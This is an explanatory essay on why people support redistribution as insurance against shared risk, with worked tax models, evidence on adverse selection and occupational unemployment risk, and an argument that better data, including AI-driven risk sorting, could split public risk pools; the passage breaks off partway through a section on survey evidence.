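# How perceived shared risk sustains support for redistribution, and what AI would change

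## What does it mean to support redistribution as insurance?

Redistribution is the use of taxes and transfers to leave some people with more, and others with less, than the market gave them. Pensions, unemployment benefits and public health care all do this. Friedman and Iversen, in *Status Defense Against Probabilistic Justice*, put public insurance against risks like old age, unemployment and illness at between a quarter and a third of national income in the rich democracies. Many people support these schemes even though they can expect to get back less than they pay in. One explanation from political economy, the study of how economic interests and politics shape each other, is that they are buying insurance because they might be in need one day.

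An example from private health insurance shows how the arithmetic works. Iversen and Rehm (2021), in *Big Data and the Welfare State*, recount that one of them fell ill while they were writing the book. Diagnosis and treatment took two CAT scans, two MRIs, 15 hours of surgery and a week in hospital, at a cost of more than $250,000. Nothing in the patient's family history or behaviour had given any warning. An uninsured worker might have lost savings, house and perhaps job. The insurer paid, and the cost to each policyholder, if all of them shared it equally, was less than one cent. (A quarter of a million dollars divided among 25 million people is exactly a cent each.)

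Those policyholders form a risk pool, a group whose contributions cover one another's losses. Joining makes sense for people who are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain income to a gamble with the same average. Most people are risk-averse because a dollar matters more to them when they have less money. They will pay a little in ordinary years to avoid ruin in a bad one, even if premiums are somewhat higher than the average payout.

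Social insurance applies the same principle through compulsory public schemes, in which all members contribute and those who fall ill, lose work or grow old receive payments. Contributions usually depend on income, which the state can observe, rather than on risk, which it traditionally could not. The healthy therefore pay for the sick, and high earners pay more than low earners for the same cover.

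Some of this redistribution moves money between stages of the same person's life. Pension contributions narrow the gap between workers and retired people this year, but workers get the money back when they retire. Bartels and Neumann (2020) compared redistribution in a single year with redistribution over the long run in six countries. Germany redistributes a great deal each year, but in the long run it redistributed relatively less between individuals than the United Kingdom or the United States.

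### Four reasons for the same vote

People who support redistribution as insurance do so because they might need it themselves. This motive is easy to confuse with present self-interest, which requires no thought about the future. The standard account of present self-interest comes from work by the economists Romer, Meltzer and Richard in the 1970s and 1980s. In its simplest version, the state taxes all incomes at one rate and pays everyone the same sum. If taxation wastes nothing, people who earn less than the average do best with a tax of 100 per cent, and people who earn more do best with no tax. *The Externalities of Inequality* (Rueda and Stegmueller, 2016) shows how much more the poor have at stake. Between 2001 and 2005, benefits made up 71.7 per cent of the disposable income of the poorest tenth of Western European households, while taxes took 27.7 per cent of the market income of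 the richest tenth.

Contrary to that account, the rich do not oppose redistribution everywhere. Rueda and Stegmueller found that affluent people in the more unequal regions of Western Europe support it more than affluent people in the more equal ones, and they attribute the difference to concern about crime. This support is still self-interested, but the benefit these people expect is a safer neighbourhood rather than a welfare payment. People can also fear other ways that poverty and inequality harm everyone. In two surveys of 6,731 Americans for *The Consequences of Inequality*, most respondents believed that inequality has a wide range of bad effects on society. Videos that changed those beliefs also changed views on redistribution, and the beliefs mattered about as much as broad views on economic fairness.

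The remaining motive is fairness, or concern for others. It depends heavily on why people think some have more than others, so *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) covers beliefs about the sources of inequality alongside ideas of what is fair. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Preferences For Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* (Durante and Putterman, 2007), the tax rates participants chose responded strongly to whether incomes depended on how well people had done a task. In healthcare, concern for others may even be the more dependable motive. Participants in the experiments of *The politics of pooling risk* (2025) often paid to subsidise vulnerable people when they could, while survey respondents who were vulnerable themselves did not usually want more government involvement. The evidence for self-concern was mixed, though, since vulnerable participants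 in the experiments often did want more healthcare. The study concludes that healthcare follows a different logic from the rest of the welfare state.

People can support raising unemployment benefit for different reasons. A laid-off warehouse worker wants the money, and a bank clerk wants protection because the branch may close next year. A tenured professor thinks that people who lose their jobs in a recession have done nothing to deserve it, and a shopkeeper worries that high unemployment will lead to theft. All four would give the same answer in a survey. One person may also hold all of these reasons and be unable to say which matters most.

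To separate the insurance motive from a dislike of inequality, researchers look for people who lack one of them. *Risk aversion and inequity aversion in demand for unemployment benefits* (Backus and Esteller-Moré, 2016) used Spain's public employees, whose jobs are almost impossible to lose. When local unemployment rises, these employees see more hardship around them but face hardly any more risk themselves, so a change in their views is unlikely to come from fear for their own jobs. Across Spanish workers, higher local unemployment went with more demand for spending on unemployment benefits. The pattern fitted an insurance motive and gave little support to a dislike of inequality. The result covers only one country and one benefit, which is unusually closely tied to a visible risk. *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* (Durante, Putterman and van der Weele, 2013) used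 the greater control of a laboratory to vary whether the person choosing the tax knew their own income and whether the tax affected them at all.

*The insurance value of state tax-and-transfer programs* (Hoynes and Luttmer, 2011) estimates what this insurance is worth, using American household records from 1968 to 2004 and looking ten years ahead from each point. It counts gains and losses that a household could have predicted as redistribution, and protection against changes it could not have predicted as insurance. The redistributive value of state taxes and transfers fell sharply as income rose, but the insurance value rose with income, and the sum was positive for three quarters of the population. Many people who would lose on a simple count of taxes and benefits therefore gain once insurance is included. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because it assumes that households have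 no savings and no help from relatives.

### Why the preferred tax equals one's own risk

Friedman and Iversen give the logic of the insurance motive in a model small enough to fit in a footnote. A person earns *y* in a good year and loses all earnings with probability *p*. The state takes a share *t* of everyone's earnings and pays a flat benefit *b* to those who have lost theirs. The person's wellbeing, which economists call utility, rises with the natural logarithm of income. Under a logarithm equal percentage changes count equally: going from $10,000 to $20,000 adds as much as going from $20,000 to $40,000. Each further dollar is worth less than the one before, so the person is risk-averse. Before knowing what kind of year it will be, the person can expect a utility of

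(1 − *p*) × ln(*y*(1 − *t*)) + *p* × ln(*b*)

The left-hand part is take-home pay in a good year, weighted by the chance of a good year. The right-hand part is the benefit, weighted by the chance of needing it.

The benefit has to come out of the pool. If the budget balances and administration costs nothing, the total paid out equals the total taken in, so doubling the tax rate doubles the benefit. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which means that everything else (the person's own wage, the average wage, the number of claimants) separates off into terms that the tax rate does not affect. The part that depends on the tax is

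(1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *t*) + *p* × ln(*t*)

A small tax increase lowers the person's expected utility in proportion to (1 − *p*)/(1 − *t*), through lower pay in good years, and raises it in proportion to *p*/*t*, through a higher benefit in bad years. The two effects balance only at the best rate, *t* = *p*. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of losing their income therefore wants a 5 per cent tax.

Suppose 1,000 people each earn $40,000 and 50 of them lose their jobs. For each tax, the last column below shows the guaranteed income that a person would find as good as facing the risk.

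| Tax rate | Take-home pay in work | Benefit out of work | Equally good certain income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40,000 | $0 | none: any certain income is better |
| 2% | $39,200 | $15,200 | $37,390 |
| 5% | $38,000 | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| 10% | $36,000 | $76,000 | $37,370 |

Average income is $38,000 in every row, so the whole gain comes from moving money from years when people have plenty to years when they have nothing.

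The wage drops out because, with logarithmic utility, only proportional changes in income matter. For a colleague in the same pool who earns $80,000 and faces the same 5 per cent risk, an extra percentage point of tax costs $800 instead of $400, but this is the same fraction of pay, and it raises the flat benefit by the same fraction for both. The higher earner can afford more cover but gets it on worse terms, since contributions rise with pay and the benefit does not, and here the two effects cancel exactly.

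They cancel only for this degree of risk aversion. *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution* (Moene and Wallerstein 2001) uses the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which equals one for the logarithm. When benefits go only to people without earnings, and two workers face the same risk, the better-paid one wants more insurance if the coefficient is above one, less if it is below one, and the same amount if it is exactly one. Estimates usually put it at one or higher. If it is above one, an increase in inequality that pulls the typical wage further below the average should weaken support for benefits to people out of work. It should strengthen support for benefits to people in work, where present self-interest matters more. Moene and Wallerstein checked the first prediction against spending in 18 rich countries between 1980 and 1995, and the countries with more unequal pay did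 spend less on insurance against lost income. Rich people in general don't necessarily want more insurance than poor people, because they usually face less risk.

The simple model also leaves out the effect of taxes and benefits on how much people work, and including it pushes the preferred tax below *p*. The incentive costs can be large. McGee and O'Connell (2025), in *Risk Protection and Redistribution in the Design of Social Insurance*, estimate that each additional dollar of American unemployment benefit provides 43 cents of value from protection against risk and 10 cents from redistribution, but has 71 cents of incentive costs.

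### Why the market does not sell this insurance

Even if people want this cover, few private companies sell it, mainly because of adverse selection. An insurer that cannot tell safe customers from risky ones has to charge them all a similar price. People who know they are at high risk find the price a bargain and buy the most cover, while people who know they are safe find it too expensive and leave. The average claim then rises, so the insurer raises the price, which drives out the safest remaining customers. This repeats until only the riskiest customers are left or the product disappears.

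PayCheck Guardian began selling unemployment insurance in the United States in 2008 and stopped in 2009. Industry consultants blamed customers who "know their situation better than an insurance company might". Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, tested that explanation using a survey that asked workers over 50 for the percentage chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months. Their answers predicted who later lost their job, even after Hendren allowed for industry, occupation, wage, length of service and other facts that an insurer could check. In a separate panel of households, food spending was already falling one to two years before a worker lost their job.

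Hendren then compared the markup workers would pay over the average payout with the markup insurers would need. On the more generous of the estimates, workers would pay perhaps 60 per cent. Insurers would need at least 70 per cent to cover the high-risk workers they would attract, and the central estimates were above 300 per cent. Insurers therefore could not make a profit at any price.

Sweden offers a more direct test, because workers there choose how much unemployment cover to hold. Everyone has a low basic benefit, and workers who pay a premium can replace 80 per cent of their earnings up to a cap. *Risk-based Selection in Unemployment Insurance* (Landais, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) found that people who bought the extra cover were about 2.3 times as likely to be unemployed as people who did not. Only 25 to 30 per cent of that difference came from riskier people choosing to buy. The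 rest came from moral hazard, the tendency of people to spend more time out of work because they have good cover. *Identifying Selection in Social Insurance* (Ejrnaes and Hochguertel, 2026) examined only who chooses to join in Denmark, where unemployment insurance is also voluntary. Riskier people signing up accounted for about two percentage points of the gap in unemployment risk between insured and uninsured people. Another one and a half points came from selection on moral hazard, meaning that people whose time out of work would grow most with cover are also likelier to buy it. Together the two kinds of selection explained two-thirds of the gap.

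So adverse selection is real, but it does not settle how generous a compulsory scheme should be. Landais and colleagues conclude that forcing the remaining Swedes to buy the extra cover would do more harm than good, and that a compulsory minimum with a subsidised option on top can work better. Private insurers also struggle with recessions, which put so many people out of work at once that pooling fails and the state is left as the insurer of last resort. For many other risks, private cover comes too late in life, since nobody can take out a policy against the family they are born into. *Social Insurance, Incentives, and Risk Taking* estimates that 85 per cent of social insurance covers risks for which no private policy would have been available.

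Compulsory insurance keeps low-risk people in the pool, but in a democracy a majority has to vote for it. Iversen and Rehm argue that the early welfare state had such a majority because workers and much of the middle class faced dangers that few of them could predict. In the worked example, all 1,000 people face a 5 per cent risk and want a 5 per cent tax. Suppose instead that 900 face no risk and the other 100 face a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. There are still about 50 losses to cover, but the 100 now want a 50 per cent tax and the 900 want none.

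Real societies fall between those two cases. Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger (2012), in *Insecure Alliances*, argue that support for the welfare state is narrow where the poor and the insecure are mostly the same people, and broader where they are different people. Better information about who is at risk can move a society towards the divided case even if the risks stay the same, and AI might do so by changing the risks. The 900 would then lose their insurance motive, and the scheme would depend on whether fairness, sympathy and fear of disorder kept them paying. Almost all the evidence concerns ordinary layoffs, illness and old age, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation.

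## Why does support change when people learn their own risk?

Ten workers each earn $40,000 and belong to the same unemployment scheme. Seven have a 4 per cent chance of losing all their earnings next year and three have a 24 per cent chance, so the average risk is 10 per cent. Nobody yet knows which group they are in, so each worker's best guess of their own risk is the average. In the simple model, a worker's preferred tax rate equals their own risk, so all ten want a tax of 10 per cent.

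Then a list appears that names the three. They now want a tax of 24 per cent, the other seven want 4 per cent, and seven votes beat three. The jobs are exactly as safe as before, and just as many people will lose them. (The ten stand for a large workforce in the same proportions, so that one worker in ten loses a job each year.)

The seven can do better still by leaving the common pool and forming their own. In the common pool one worker in ten claims, so a 4 per cent contribution pays for a benefit of $14,400. In a pool of the seven alone only one in 25 claims, so the same contribution pays for $38,400, their full take-home pay. The table shows the guaranteed income that each worker would find as good as facing the risk.

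| Arrangement | Worker at 4% risk | Worker at 24% risk | Worker who does not yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, 10% tax | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| One pool, 4% tax | $36,920 | $30,350 | $34,810 |
| Two pools, each charging its members' own risk | $38,400 | $30,400 | $35,800 |

The seven gain with each step down the table. The three lose more than $5,500 either way, because a common pool that pays only $14,400 is about as bad for them as paying the full price of their own risk. Before the list comes out, a worker prefers the common pool at 10 per cent to both alternatives, but there is a seven in ten chance that the same worker will vote against it once the list is public.

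### Income, risk and the voter in the middle

Everyone in the example earns the same wage. Political economists started with the opposite case, in which wages differ and risk plays no part. In Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard's model (1981), the median voter decides the tax, because half of the other voters want a higher tax and half want a lower one, and no proposal can win without the median voter's support. A few very high incomes pull the average above the median voter's income. If the median voter earns $40,000 and the average is $50,000, a 10 per cent tax paid out in equal shares costs that voter $4,000 and returns $5,000. Higher taxes also discourage work, so the median voter wants to raise the tax only until the lost income cancels the gain. If top incomes then grow until the average is $60,000, the same tax returns $6,000, so more inequality should lead to more redistribution.

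By most accounts, redistribution has not kept pace with inequality. Alt and Iversen (2017) note in *Inequality, Labor Market Segmentation, and Preferences for Redistribution* that wage inequality and structural unemployment, the kind that persists even in good times, grew in the rich democracies over three decades without an offsetting expansion of redistribution.

Moene and Wallerstein's model offers one explanation. It implies that, at the same risk, lower-paid workers want less cover against losing their earnings when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above one. With a coefficient of two and a 5 per cent risk, a worker on the average wage wants a 5 per cent tax, one on 81 per cent of the average wants 4.5 per cent, and one on 64 per cent wants 4.0 per cent. If top pay rises so that the typical worker slips from 81 to 64 per cent of the average, that worker's preferred tax falls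 by about a tenth, because each point of tax now funds a larger benefit and the worker takes part of the gain as a lower tax.

Most welfare states also pay something to people in work, and then both motives operate at once. Alt and Iversen derive the preferred tax for this case, using the logarithm again:

*p* × *r* / (*r* − *k*)

Here *p* is the risk, *r* is a person's income as a multiple of the average, and *k* is the share of benefits going to people in work divided by the share of people who are in work. With a 5 per cent risk and *k* at 0.2, someone on half the average income wants a tax of 8.3 per cent, someone on the average 6.3 per cent, and someone on twice the average 5.6 per cent. If all benefits go to people out of work, *k* is zero and all three want 5 per cent.

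Philipp Rehm studied how risk is spread. Like income, the risk of unemployment is skewed: most people have a low risk and a few have a very high one. But a median voter with below-average income gains from redistribution, while a median voter with below-average risk pays for other people's losses. In the ten-worker example, the median worker's risk is 4 per cent and the average is 10 per cent. If risk becomes more unequal, so that the seven low-risk workers face 2 per cent and the other three face 28.7 per cent, the average is still 10 per cent, but the majority now wants a tax of only 2 per cent.

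Which effect is stronger depends on whether the same people have low pay and high risk. Alt and Iversen call this overlap segmentation, and they measure it as the ratio, *s*, of the riskier group's risk to the other group's. The majority's preferred tax is then the average risk divided by 1 + *m* × (*s* − 1), where *m* is the riskier group's share of workers. In the example of ten workers, the average risk is 10 per cent, *m* is 0.3 and *s* is six, so the majority wants a tax of 10 ÷ 2.5, or 4 per cent. If *s* were two and the average risk the same, the majority would want 7.7 per cent.

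Alt and Iversen apply the formula to ethnic divisions. If minority workers hold most of the insecure jobs, majority voters can infer from the make-up of the poor that their own risk is low. Support for redistribution will then fall even if nobody is prejudiced. Other researchers explain the same fall by a loss of sympathy with poor people who seem different. The two explanations make nearly identical predictions, so it is hard to tell whether a majority that has turned against redistribution has lost sympathy with the poor or sees less risk to itself. When Alt and Iversen compared measures of both in surveys of 58,315 people, the concentration of minority workers in insecure jobs had the more consistent effect.

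### What people lose by knowing

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can destroy insurance that would have benefited everyone. If a hundred householders insure one another against fire, and a reliable forecast then identifies the one house that will burn, nobody will insure that house and the other owners no longer need cover. Unless the forecast helps prevent the fire, its only effect is to leave one owner with the whole loss. Before the forecast came out, all hundred owners would have paid something to keep it secret.

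The list of risky jobs gives chances instead of certainties, but it does the same kind of harm. For a worker who has not yet seen it, the list costs about $200 a year if the workers then split into two pools, and about $1,200 if they stay together and the majority cuts the tax to 4 per cent. The loss is larger under the vote because everyone could still buy full cover at some price in the market.

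Hirshleifer's problem differs from adverse selection, in which customers know something the insurer does not. Compulsory membership solves adverse selection, but it cannot solve Hirshleifer's problem, in which everyone knows the same thing and a majority no longer wants the scheme. If the ten workers had signed a binding contract before the list came out, the list would not have affected their insurance. Information can be worth more than the insurance it destroys if it helps people avoid the loss. A worker who learns that their job will disappear can retrain, and a patient who learns of a weak heart can have it treated.

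People may also learn, or hope, that their incomes will rise. Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok (2001) asked whether voters with below-average incomes could sensibly oppose redistribution for this reason. Suppose three people earn $20,000, $40,000 and $90,000, so two of the three earn less than the $50,000 average. In a few years, they expect to earn $30,000, $55,000 and $65,000. The average will still be $50,000, but the person in the middle now expects to be above it. If the tax they choose today will still apply then, two of the three will vote against redistribution.

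The result holds only if expected future income rises quickly with present income at the bottom and slowly at the top. The policy must also be hard to reverse, and voters must not be too risk-averse, because uncertainty about their future income gives them a reason to want redistribution as insurance. Bénabou and Ok concluded from American data that the demand for insurance probably outweighed the hope of moving up.

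### How better data could split a national pool

Iversen and Rehm's *Big Data and the Welfare State* uses these ideas to explain how the welfare state grew and how it might shrink. *An introduction to “Big Data and the Welfare State”* (Iversen and Rehm, 2022) describes a "triple challenge": information polarises what people want, it makes private insurance workable, and private insurance, once it exists, polarises people further and lowers support for the public scheme.

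Polarisation starts when people's beliefs about their own risk diverge. Iversen and Rehm (2021), in *The Data Revolution and the Transformation of Social Protection*, treat a person's estimate of their own risk as a weighted average of two numbers: the average risk for everyone and a signal about that person. The signal gets more weight as information improves. In the ten-worker example, workers with no information all believe their risk is 10 per cent. With half the weight on an accurate signal, the seven low-risk workers believe theirs is 7 per cent and the three high-risk workers believe theirs is 17 per cent. With full information, these beliefs become 4 and 24 per cent. The gap between the taxes the two groups want grows from zero to 10 points and then to 20.

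When few people know much about their own risk, most of them support broad public insurance. Iversen and Rehm think this happened when the welfare state expanded after the Second World War. When people know their own risk but insurers do not, adverse selection ruins the private market. People at middling risk then prefer a public scheme, in which they subsidise riskier people and safer people subsidise them. The low-risk minority objects but has to pay anyway. In this account, the welfare state came about because a majority used the state's power to compel a minority, not because of the gain in efficiency.

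If insurers know as much as their customers, they can sell a separate plan to each risk group. Everyone below the average risk then gets a better deal from a private plan than from the public pool, as long as private cover is no less efficient. If most people are below the average, a self-interested majority might vote to privatise. Iversen and Rehm think health fits this description, because about half of American health spending in 2009 went on 5 per cent of the population. But that figure overstates how unequal the *known* risks are. Some of the 5 per cent had as little warning as the co-author who needed 15 hours of surgery. As Iversen and Rehm note, much of the spending is also on old people, and nearly everyone expects to be old.

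Customers volunteer much of the information that insurers use. John Hancock, one of the largest American life insurers, gave customers activity trackers that recorded steps, heart rate and sleep, and charged less to those who lived healthily. In 2018 it announced that it would stop selling traditional policies. Medical tests from independent laboratories also let people prove that they are healthy. AI matters here as a tool for sorting people into risk groups, not as a cause of job losses.

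Privacy law gives limited protection against this sorting, because people at low risk want to prove it. Suppose that four of the seven safe workers show an insurer proof of their low risk and the other three refuse on principle. The insurer cannot tell those three from the three workers at high risk, and the average risk of the six is 14 per cent. The safe workers who refused must therefore pay premiums based on a 14 per cent risk when their own is 4 per cent. Most people in that position will give in, and once all of them have, the insurer can conclude that anyone who offers no proof is at high risk.

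### Paying twice

Private alternatives to public insurance change what people want from the state even before they buy any. *Theoretical Framework* (2022), the second chapter of the book, argues that people who subsidise a public scheme will still support it if it is the only insurance available, because they want good hospitals for themselves and can get them only by paying more tax. If they can buy treatment elsewhere, they have much less reason to vote for higher spending.

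People who leave a public insurance scheme usually still pay tax for it, so buying cover elsewhere is expensive. A family that pays $4,000 in health taxes and buys a private plan for $3,500 spends $7,500 and uses only the private plan. Political economists call this the double-payment problem. It keeps many well-off people in public schemes and gives them a reason to push for better ones. Political fights over insurance are therefore often about the terms of leaving, such as whether leavers get a tax credit, whether they can come back, and whether private cover replaces the public service or adds to it.

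The double payment shrinks as more people opt out, because fewer voters then want to spend money on the public scheme and taxes for it fall. Iversen and Rehm conclude that everyone who can afford private cover has a threshold of private membership at which leaving becomes worthwhile. Suppose each of the seven safe workers would leave once three others had. If nobody has left, nobody will, and the common pool can last indefinitely. If the government offers a tax credit that tempts three of them out, the other four follow. A temporary policy can therefore determine whether the same people, with the same risks, end up with a mostly public system or a mostly private one.

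Denmark is an example of how far private cover can spread in a country with a generous public system. Nearly 2.2 million private-sector employees, in a population of 5.8 million, have private health insurance through their employers. Professionals in particular use it where they find the public service inadequate. Another Danish plan sells extra cover to individuals who can document good health. But these plans supplement the public system, and the Danes who hold them still pay for it through their taxes. There is large demand for more than the public service offers, but these figures alone are not evidence that support for it has dropped.

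Governments can also add market features to the public scheme. Iversen and Rehm expect some governments to offer more choice of provider, charge higher fees for treatment, subsidise supplementary cover, or refuse to pay for procedures such as obesity surgery. These changes can shift costs on to people at high risk while the scheme remains public.

### Evidence from life insurance and credit

Insurers and lenders don't disclose their records and algorithms, so Iversen and Rehm have to rely mostly on indirect evidence. To estimate what life insurers know, they use the spread of reliable diagnostic tests and data on life expectancy for people with each disease. In *Private Markets for Life and Health Insurance* (2022), they find that private life insurance is more developed in countries and years with better information, although the relationship depends on which parties govern. They had expected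 the market to grow faster under right-wing governments. The finding supports the claim that information helps private insurance grow. It is only weak evidence about how voters behave, because life insurance was mostly private to begin with and voters had no large public scheme to abandon.

Iversen and Rehm's evidence on credit is about interest rates. These have become an important part of people's standard of living because household debt in the rich democracies rose from an average of 90 per cent of disposable income in 1995 to about 150 per cent in 2019. *Information and Financialization* (Iversen and Rehm 2022) starts with a lender that cannot tell borrowers apart and must charge them all the same rate, so safe borrowers pay for the defaults of risky ones. With better data, the lender can charge each borrower according to risk. Poorer people are more likely to default, so they pay more,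 which widens the gap between what rich and poor people have left after interest.

Two policy changes provide tests of parts of this argument. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the American government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from banks and had absorbed most of the risk of default. New rules later moved some of that risk back to the lenders, who responded by collecting more information and sorting borrowers more finely. In Germany, the Hartz IV reform cut unemployment benefits and made them harder to get, and inequality in home ownership rose.

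The German case suggests that unemployment insurance makes borrowing cheaper, a benefit few voters are likely to notice. Lenders know that people with good unemployment benefits can usually keep up their payments after a layoff, so they charge these borrowers less. A worker in an insecure job can get a cheaper mortgage because of unemployment insurance without ever claiming it. Cutting the benefit raises that worker's borrowing costs even in years when they keep their job.

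None of this shows that better-informed people withdraw support from public insurance, which is the last step of the argument. For that, Iversen and Rehm use surveys about unemployment and the case of Swedish unemployment funds that for some years charged members according to the risk of their occupation.

### Where the argument runs into trouble

Iversen and Rehm accept that the market cannot take over everything, and old age is the clearest case. Medical costs are concentrated at the end of life, so the young and healthy have to pay for the old. They will do so willingly only if someone guarantees that the next generation will pay for them in turn, and no private company can make that promise. Almost everywhere the state insures old people's health, even in the United States, through Medicare. Private lifetime savings accounts could cover part of the cost, as they do in some German health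 plans, but insuring old age has proved one of the hardest problems for markets to solve.

Poverty is even harder to insure against because much of it lasts for years, which means steady transfers from people who are not poor. Here too, only a government can credibly promise those people that the scheme will still exist if they become poor themselves. Medicaid, the American health scheme for the poor, has broad support among other Americans, some of whom will need it after long-term care has used up their savings. Unemployment is also hard to insure against because private insurers cannot cover recessions alone.

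Politics also slows the change. Governments can forbid insurers to offer lower prices to low-risk customers, and left-wing parties have the most reason to do so because their voters tend to have lower incomes and higher risks. Voters are also wary of giving up a familiar public benefit for an unfamiliar private one. Iversen and Rehm warn that "pressure to marketize is not the same as privatization". They expect sharper conflict over how generous the public scheme should be and who should pay for it where governments block the market.

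Recent American history includes at least one large counterexample to Iversen and Rehm's theory, the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The law extended health cover to millions of people and stopped insurers from charging the sick more, at a time when health data were improving quickly. *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?* (2025), by the philosopher Lisa Herzog, quotes a reviewer who found the logic of Iversen and Rehm's book "difficult to square" with the act. Iversen and Rehm see the act as one side of a struggle over how widely to share risk, since private insurance outside it continued to break up into smaller pools, usually one for each large company. That is a fair description of American health care, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory can then explain both more sharing of risk and less.

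Herzog adds that data could also strengthen the case for sharing. The same records that reveal a person's risk can reveal its causes, such as genes, schooling, or a neighbourhood with no shop that sells fresh food. People who learn that their low risk is mostly luck may find it harder to believe that they deserve to pay less. This argument relies on fairness to sustain support that the insurance motive no longer sustains, and it is unclear whether it would persuade many voters.

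Illness may also be hard to predict. One commenter on Herzog's essay, who claimed knowledge of insurance but gave no source, wrote that credit score, age and address explain about 60 per cent of the variation in losses on car and home insurance. The commenter argued that health has no comparable predictors, because even genetic data rarely predict the expensive cases, such as prolonged cancer or memory illness. If that is right, individual health risks will become known much more slowly than driving risks. *Personalizing solidarity?*, a study of self-tracking in health insurance, makes the related point that data have no effect until a company has the systems to act on them.

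### Uncertainty and social status

Iversen and Rehm borrow the image of the veil from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it or the odds of ending up in any place. He argued that they would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible. In the ten-worker example this means a 10 per cent tax, because that rate makes the benefit equal to take-home pay. Self-interested people who guess that their risk is average choose the same rate.

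Friedman and Iversen (2024), in *Probabilistic justice against status defense*, think the second of these routes explains much more about real politics. Rawls had a good reason to rule out probabilities, since people who know their odds can use their power to bargain for rules that suit them. But this also led him to overlook the groups who supported insurance *because* they knew they shared a danger, and who were a major force behind the welfare state. In an earlier draft, they say more bluntly that it is implausible for people to know nothing of their own risks, and point out that anyone walking through a working-class district a century ago could see the unemployment, illness and poverty that drove the demand for reform.

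In the economist John Harsanyi's account, people first assume that their risk is the population average, then revise that estimate as they learn from workmates, neighbours and unions. This explains why support can decline over time, which a permanent veil of ignorance cannot. It also explains why the design of the first scheme has a lasting influence. Where a broad risk pool lets unlucky families stay in their homes and keep their children at the same schools, people go on living alongside others with different fortunes, and their estimates stay close to the average. Narrow pools separate people, so their estimates drift apart until they match the original division.

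Friedman and Iversen then ask what happens when uncertainty about the future combines with status division, meaning how sharply incomes, schools, neighbourhoods and prospects separate social groups. Uncertainty and status division can each be high or low, which gives four cases.

| | Low status division | High status division |
|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | Probabilistic justice: broad social insurance | Status anxiety: could go either way |
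| Low uncertainty | Contested solidarism: sharing under strain | Status defence: stable barriers between groups |

Friedman and Iversen use "probabilistic justice" for the principle that people who face the same chance of misfortune, and pay their share, should get the same help when it comes. The principle has the best prospects where people live similar lives and cannot tell who will be unlucky, which is roughly the position of the ten workers before the list. Contested solidarism describes the same kind of society after people have learned more about who is at risk. Incomes are still fairly equal, but workers in safe occupations begin to ask why they should pay so much for the others. In their draft, Friedman and Iversen place the Nordic countries here from the 1990s onwards.

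Under status defence, people know roughly where they stand and expect to stay there. They seek security by protecting their position, using rules such as restrictive zoning, which keeps poorer families out of a neighbourhood by limiting what can be built there. National insurance has little appeal to them because they do not believe they share a fate with the rest of the country.

The most unsettled case combines high uncertainty with high status division, and Friedman and Iversen think many rich democracies are in it now. In the simple model, people who fear a large loss want more insurance. But where inequality is high, a fall may mean a different neighbourhood, worse schools and the loss of useful friends, which ordinary benefits can't fully make up for. People may then try to prevent the fall instead, by keeping immigrants out of jobs and benefits or newcomers out of good school districts.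 So greater risk does not necessarily increase support for sharing it, even among people who know they are exposed.

They argue that the outcome depends partly on politics and on which ideas of fairness win. They compare the present with the industrial revolution, which also brought high inequality and uncertainty. It eventually led to the welfare state, but it also produced a conservative backlash that arguably fed fascism in parts of Europe. They do not test the four cases statistically. The recent evidence they cite is less gloomy than Alt and Iversen's: Western European governments have raised spending on social insurance and public services considerably, and the incomes of the bottom and middle thirds, after taxes and benefits, have largely kept pace with economic growth. They think the United States has moved dangerously close to status defence.

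## Do people with riskier jobs want more redistribution?

Friedman and Iversen worry that fear of becoming worse off can turn people against sharing. In the simple insurance model, people more likely to lose their income should instead want more public protection. Political scientists have tested this by surveying thousands of people about what the government should do and comparing their answers with how risky their jobs are.

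### What makes a job risky

No survey records a person's true chance of losing their income, so researchers need a proxy. In *An Asset Theory of Social Policy Preferences*, Iversen and Soskice (2001) used how easily a worker's skills transfer to other employers. They treated training as an investment whose value depends on whether other employers will pay for it. Many firms need a bookkeeper, but only a few need someone who can run one kind of paper machine. Suppose a bookkeeper and a machine operator each earn $40,000 and have a 5 per cent chance of being laid off. If the bookkeeper finds similar work in two months, the layoff costs about $6,700 in lost pay. If the operator spends a year out of work and then takes a job that pays 30 per cent less, the layoff costs $40,000 in the first year and $12,000 in every later year.

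Iversen and Soskice found that people with more specific skills wanted more social spending, using opinion surveys from eleven rich democracies. They inferred how specific people's skills were from the international classification of occupations. They treated a group's skills as specialised if the classification split it into many narrow occupations relative to the number of people working in it, and they adjusted for the general level of skill. They also suggest that educational systems help to explain why some countries protect workers more than others, since schools and apprenticeships determine which skills voters have. Critics of this part of the theory say that neither the political history of countries with small welfare states nor the way their workers learn skills supports the idea that these workers were content to go without protection.

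Philipp Rehm prefers a simpler measure, the unemployment rate of a person's occupation. Workers usually lose more by changing occupation than by changing industry, so occupation is a better guide to the consequences of a layoff. The rate reflects both how often people lose their jobs and how long they stay out of work. If 5 per cent of bookkeepers and 5 per cent of machine operators lose their jobs each year, but the bookkeepers are out of work for two months and the machine operators for a year, their unemployment rates will be about 0.8 and 5 per cent respectively. The rate does not capture any pay cut that follows a job loss.

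Ranking occupations by unemployment rate often gives a different order from ranking them by skill specificity, by how routine the work is, or by how easily a firm could move it abroad, so a voter can be at low risk by one measure and at high risk by another.

### How far opinions differ

*Risk Inequality and the Polarized American Electorate* (Rehm 2010) gives the clearest estimate of the size of the effect. Rehm calculated unemployment rates for about 380 American occupations and matched them to people in the General Social Survey, which asks whether the government ought to reduce income differences between rich and poor. With income, education, race, sex, age, region and church attendance held constant, the predicted chance of supporting redistribution was 41 per cent for people in occupations with almost no unemployment and about 50 per cent for people in occupations with a rate of 12.4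 per cent. Nine in ten people were in occupations with a rate below 12.4 per cent.

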